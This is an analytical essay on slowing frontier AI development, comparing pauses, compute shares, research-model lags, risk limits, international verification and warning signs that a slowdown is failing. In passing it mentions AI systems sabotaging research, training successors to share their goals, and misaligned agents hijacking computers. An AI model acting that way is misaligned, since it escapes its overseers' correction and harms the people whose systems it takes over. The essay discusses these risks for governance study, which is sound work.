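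These cases are good evidence that societies can slow a valuable technology, but not that doing so is wise. The ban on strep A trials may have led to many deaths, the kind of loss Bostrom warns about. Rival AI companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to be first, and companies did not compete on that scale to produce penicillin. Grace doesn't claim to know whether anyone should slow AI. Her first guess is a strong "probably", and she is more confident that the option deserves as much thought as technical work gets.

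A small chance of success is no reason to reject a slowdown if people accept similar odds for alignment research. But an unsuccessful campaign for a pause can discredit later warnings or unite the industry against modest rules, whereas an unsuccessful alignment project usually just wastes money and time, though it may also advance capabilities. It is therefore fair to ask supporters of a slowdown for more evidence than alignment researchers about what happens if they fail, but not for better odds of success.

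## Choosing a form of slowdown and noticing when it fails

The harm a failed slowdown does depends on its form, as does the chance of noticing the failure in time. A company that decides its own pause was a mistake can start training again the next day, while a government has to repeal its moratorium. Countries that leave a treaty may trust each other less than they did before signing it.

### Who imposes the slowdown

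Bostrom compares three cases by the harms each invites: a company that spends its own lead, a government moratorium and an international prohibition.

A company that pauses on its own avoids most of the harms on his list, but the pause ends when a rival catches up. That rival may agree to stop too if the danger is clear enough, but it may also be less careful.

A government moratorium can last longer because it also binds domestic rivals. But it makes several harms more likely, including empty paperwork, a shift of AI work to the military and what Bostrom calls self-coups, in which a country's leaders seize powers they don't legally have. He also thinks officials who impose a moratorium for practical reasons are more likely to lift it than politicians who came to power on a general movement against AI.

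An international prohibition can avoid the shift to military work if it covers all development and inspectors can verify compliance. But enforcement that tight also makes the ban more likely to become permanent. Bostrom also describes a smaller agreement for the case where American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous AI is close. Neither could risk stopping alone, but both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

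The right form of slowdown depends partly on how much time safety researchers need. The AI Futures Project estimates that American rules alone could give them at most about a year, because China would need about that long to catch up with a halted United States. An international agreement could give them years or even decades.

### Four ways for a government to pace companies

A week after employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI Futures Project tentatively proposed four options for the US government. It would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty.

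The simplest form of slowdown is a temporary pause. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle, so auditors would only need to check that nobody is training or improving models. Companies could still generate training data in advance, and their engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. The pause is meant to last only until the government has set up something better.

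The government could then set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable, a tenth of the share Gan assumes companies use for this at full speed. Companies would keep most of their revenue. But they could cheat on the customers' share by having another firm generate training data with their models and sell it back, or by training on their customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project wants companies to promise to do neither, and wants auditors inside the companies and protected whistleblowers to check that they comply.

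The share of compute reserved for safety research is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results of everything they run with that compute. A company that used it for capability research would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to their strongest models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the share at about 5%, which is small enough to accept losing even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked.

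Instead of setting shares, the government could require companies to use older models for AI research, for instance those that finished training at least nine months ago. The public would then probably get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them for this work. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. If AI speeds up research only slightly, the rule would barely slow companies' work, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

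The most ambitious option is to limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate it. Three companies at that limit for 17 months would create a total risk of about 40%, roughly the level the AI Futures Project thinks good regulation could achieve while keeping the United States ahead of China. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

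Under a risk limit, companies get credit for precautions that don't count under a speed limit. For example, a company that catches a model trying to pass on its goals to the next model can lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the first one. However, assessors have to rely on judgment, so companies will press them for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Compute shares leave less room for such pressure or punishment, because every company has to meet the same numbers.

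Gan points out that if safety researchers learn less than expected, compute shares lead to more danger and a risk limit leads to more delay. A government has to decide which would be worse.

### When a foreign rival keeps racing

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tests how such rules work when only the leading country adopts them. The scenario is the one from earlier sections, in which development takes 18 months at full speed. The rival country starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped.

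The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger ends when the first country completes the period, for instance because it uses its AI to protect everyone. In the last column, the rival's AI remains dangerous until the rival completes the period too.

| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends with the first country | Rival's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
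| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Shares of 70% for customers, 25% for safety, 5% for capability | 41% | 86% |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk limit | 97% | 99% |

The lag and the risk limit both reduce the danger from the leader's own models, but they make things worse in the middle column. They slow the leader most near the end of the period, which lets the rival draw close when the models are most dangerous. Compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

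This is a serious objection to a fixed risk limit but a weaker one to the AI Futures Project's version, which the government could relax if China sped up. Anyone who drafts such a limit should specify that adjustment from the start.

The pause with safety research does best in the middle column, but it uses up the whole lead by the time it ends, so a government that overestimated its lead by two months would fall behind. Compute shares keep the leader at least 4.5 months ahead throughout, which makes them the safer choice for a government that doesn't know how large its lead is. These percentages depend on a scenario that begins with a 75% risk, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers. The ranking also changes in the last column.

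### Amodei's three steps and what has come of them

The proposals that companies have begun to carry out are less precise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly but not stop improving, and said progress would still seem fast. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also warned that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned AI agents might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

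His first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic took this step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The idea was not entirely new, since the AI Futures Project mentions that METR, which evaluates AI models, already had similar access at Anthropic.

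Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some work, but at different times and on their own terms. Subscribers had also sued over the alleged agreement to slow down.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) explains that Amodei regards his five central elements as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. The principles are still far from becoming law, especially under a president who rejects binding rules.

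The third step, cooperation with China and other authoritarian states, has made the least progress. Amodei wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead, which gives Beijing an obvious reason to refuse.

So the step one company could take alone happened first, and the steps that depend on others have hardly begun. Permanent evaluators would make a later slowdown easier to verify, though they don't slow AI development by themselves.

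### When to start and what to stop

The AI Futures Project is confident that governments should slow AI sharply once it can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether governments should slow AI sharply now, but all support a moderate trial, such as requiring companies to devote 5 to 20% of their compute to safety research.

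Slowing down early gives officials practice and sets a precedent. It also guards against a later slowdown never happening because the government changes its mind or people can't agree that the time has come. But it uses up some of the lead before researchers have the most informative models to study. A small trial now and stronger measures later would capture much of the benefit of both slowing down early and waiting, provided that someone defines beforehand what will trigger the stronger measures.

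The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests that a government list the kinds of automated AI research likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from that work to serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. Companies would not have to slow down before the danger appeared, but the plan would require a reliable way to measure that danger.

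A slowdown can limit training or delay release, and ChinaTalk notes that governments can do both. Outlook India reports that Musk, commenting on Amodei's essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Delaying release gives up less of the lead over foreign rivals than limiting training does, but it doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. It keeps dangerous tools from criminals but leaves the public less prepared for what the companies have built.

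### How it should end

Investors and rivals can plan around a fixed date, whereas a tested condition lets a slowdown respond to what researchers learn, but only as well as the tests allow. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If nobody changes the system between tests, one with an 80% risk has less than a 1% chance of passing three in a row. But a system with a 20% risk passes all three about half the time, and one with a 10% risk about 73% of the time. Three passes can therefore rule out a very high risk, but they barely distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk.

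A sensible compromise is to end the slowdown on a set date unless a named body extends it, and to allow an extension only if the system fails a specified test. This reduces the risk of a permanent ban, because the restriction ends if nobody acts. The drawback is that opponents can end the slowdown just by blocking an extension.

A restriction can be lifted all at once or in stages. Lifting it all at once is simple and helps a company regain its lead, but capabilities can jump suddenly if an overhang has built up. In a gradual restart, companies might raise the share of compute for capability research by a few percentage points every month, with evaluators measuring the strongest internal model before each increase. A company with a rival close behind may not be able to wait that long, so gradual lifting works best when one rule covers all the competing companies.

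### Acting alone or only if others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down if certain others do too. It protects a company from losing its lead to rivals who refuse, but if they refuse, it produces no slowdown. A good one specifies which companies must join, what each must stop doing, who verifies compliance, how long the offer stays open and when participants may leave. "We would pause if everyone else did" specifies none of this, so other companies have no definite terms to accept.

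A company can make its offer to pause more credible by starting the pause unconditionally. The company in the invented case could stop for two months whatever its American rival did, and it would still be a month ahead if that rival kept its present speed. It could promise to extend the pause to six months if evaluators confirmed that the American rival had stopped too. Because the Chinese rival would keep training, the company should also reserve the right to resume if its lead over that rival fell below, say, two months. At present speeds that would happen after four months, so the pause could last the full six months only if the Chinese rival slowed down because it had no better models to copy.

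The AI Futures Project suggests a more gradual exchange. Once companies trust the same risk assessments, each can lower its risk a little and wait for the others to follow. A company that takes a small step risks only a little of its lead, but any participant can restart the race by breaking the arrangement.

Companies that make such offers directly to each other may have a legal problem, because an offer to hold back if a competitor does too resembles an invitation to an agreement that competition law forbids. They could instead submit their commitments to a government agency, which would impose the same limit on all of them once enough had volunteered. This requires the government's cooperation, but so does any waiver of competition law.

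Announcing a pause lets rivals respond to it and makes it harder to mistake for secret racing. A quiet pause attracts less political opposition and can't look like a false alarm, so it suits a company that needs only a few weeks to repair its own security. But the company can also easily resume without explaining why, which gives outsiders a reason to distrust a quiet pause.

Publicity can also spread good practice through recruitment. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies then usually take more interest in it. thezvi likes the idea but suspects some recruits name a practice mainly to fit in. He also points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can set this kind of example while in second place. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by slowing down than its argument for staying at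 the frontier implies.

### Why verification gets harder during a pause

Any agreement between countries also has to work even when they are tempted to cheat, for example by hiding chips. The AI Futures Project expects an international agreement to need equipment that monitors data centres directly, whereas auditors inside companies should be enough for domestic rules. If nobody prepares this equipment in advance, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to reassure the other.

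In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much monitoring two countries would need and how much they would pay for. The values in the example are illustrative:

- Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race.
- A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if it succeeds, while the country that keeps waiting gets 0.6. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes too and each gets 1.0.
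- Honesty therefore pays if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.
- With monitoring that would produce *m* findings a month on average, the chance of catching a cheat within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A 32% chance requires *mw* to be at least 0.383.
- Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

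Together, the last two points mean that the agreement holds only while a cheat would need at least 6.9 months (0.383/0.0556) to catch up with the leader. Growing compute shortens the catch-up time, which falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months and ends the agreement, as the section on catch-up described.

A fixed inspection standard can therefore become useless. If inspectors need ten months to detect a secret project, they are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when a cheat needs only 8.6 months to catch up. Delays in responding also shorten the agreement, to 14.8 months if the honest country needs one month to resume its own work and 10.9 months if it needs two. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never becomes worthwhile. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts 25.5 months.

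Rivals have less time to react when their computing power is more equal. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for any agreement to begin at the original cost of monitoring, though one could begin at half that cost. American restrictions on chip sales may therefore make an agreement with China easier to verify, even though they make China less willing to sign one.

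A 32% chance of detection deters a country that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but 68% of attempts to cheat would go undetected. To cut that share to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for. Governments that want near-certain detection would need much cheaper inspections or a much larger benefit from the pause.

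Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the example, the leader resumes on schedule and still completes the period first, so cheating is less dangerous if a temporary lead is little use. Either way, a six-month pause is well within these limits. For a pause of several years, negotiators would have to tighten the inspection standard over time, agree on an earlier restart or limit the growth of compute.

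### Deciding what would count as failure

Carlsmith advises supporters of restraint to keep watching for evidence that it does more harm than good. That is easier if the people in charge of a slowdown record their forecasts before it begins. The table lists seven warning signs and possible responses.

| Warning sign | Observation that would reveal it | Continue if | Change the measure if | End it if |
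|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals release faster | Rivals start training runs or order chips earlier than they had planned | The new releases come from training that began before the slowdown | Rivals bring new runs forward: shorten the slowdown or seek a common rule | Their extra speed cancels the delay, and safety gains don't make up for it |
| The lead shrinks | The average gap over several releases falls, and evaluators see the same in internal models | It shrinks no faster than forecast | It shrinks faster: allow some training and delay releases instead | A less careful rival is about to overtake, and the company's own models are not the main danger |
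| Staff leave | Resignations exceed those of the same months a year earlier | Departures stay near the usual level | Researchers join rivals' capability teams: offer them safety work or shorten the pause | Too few people remain to do the planned safety work |
| Unused chips accumulate | Companies could move more compute to training within weeks than the restart plan assumes | Rules limit how fast companies can use it for training | The reserve outgrows those rules: restart in smaller steps | A secret project could catch up before inspectors could react |
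| Safety work doesn't advance | Evaluators find that researchers have missed goals set beforehand | Most results arrive on time | Researchers lack staff, compute or suitable models: supply them | Two reviews in a row find no useful results and no promising experiments left |
| Trust falls | Officials, rivals and employees say they would be less likely to believe the next commitment | Only the general distrust of AI companies persists | People doubt the stated reasons: publish more and give evaluators more access | The loss of support for later slowdowns outweighs the remaining benefit |
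| End conditions move | The current conditions differ from those published at the start | The original rules allowed the change | Nobody can test a condition: let an independent body replace it once | Officials add new demands each time developers meet the old ones |

A single sign is rarely enough reason to end a measure. If each of the seven signs has an independent 10% chance of appearing during a six-month pause even though nothing is wrong, at least one will appear about 52% of the time. The people in charge should therefore look for a second sign that fits the first, or repeat the observation, before ending the measure. For example, a rival that releases a strong model and also doubles its chip orders is probably speeding up, but the release alone is weak evidence of that.

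The exception is when a sign leaves no time to wait. If the company leads by three months, waiting for two monthly reviews uses up most of that lead, so it needs an automatic rule for resuming when a rival gets too close. It also has to keep its training teams and equipment ready, because the longer a restart takes, the earlier it must begin.

Some signs that a slowdown is failing call for opposite responses depending on their cause. If safety work stalls because researchers have nothing left to learn from current models, a longer pause wastes time. If it stalls because managers never moved the promised staff, ending the pause would reward the company for breaking its word. Changes to the conditions for ending the pause also need checking, whether they loosen or tighten them, since a company eager to resume may weaken a test that its model keeps failing.

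Neither people who profit from resuming nor people who campaigned for the pause should make these judgments alone. Embedded evaluators can report the observations, while the company's board or the responsible agency decides what to do and publishes its reasons. If a company resumes early, it should state which of the recorded signs led to the decision, so that its rivals can judge whether to believe its next offer to stop.
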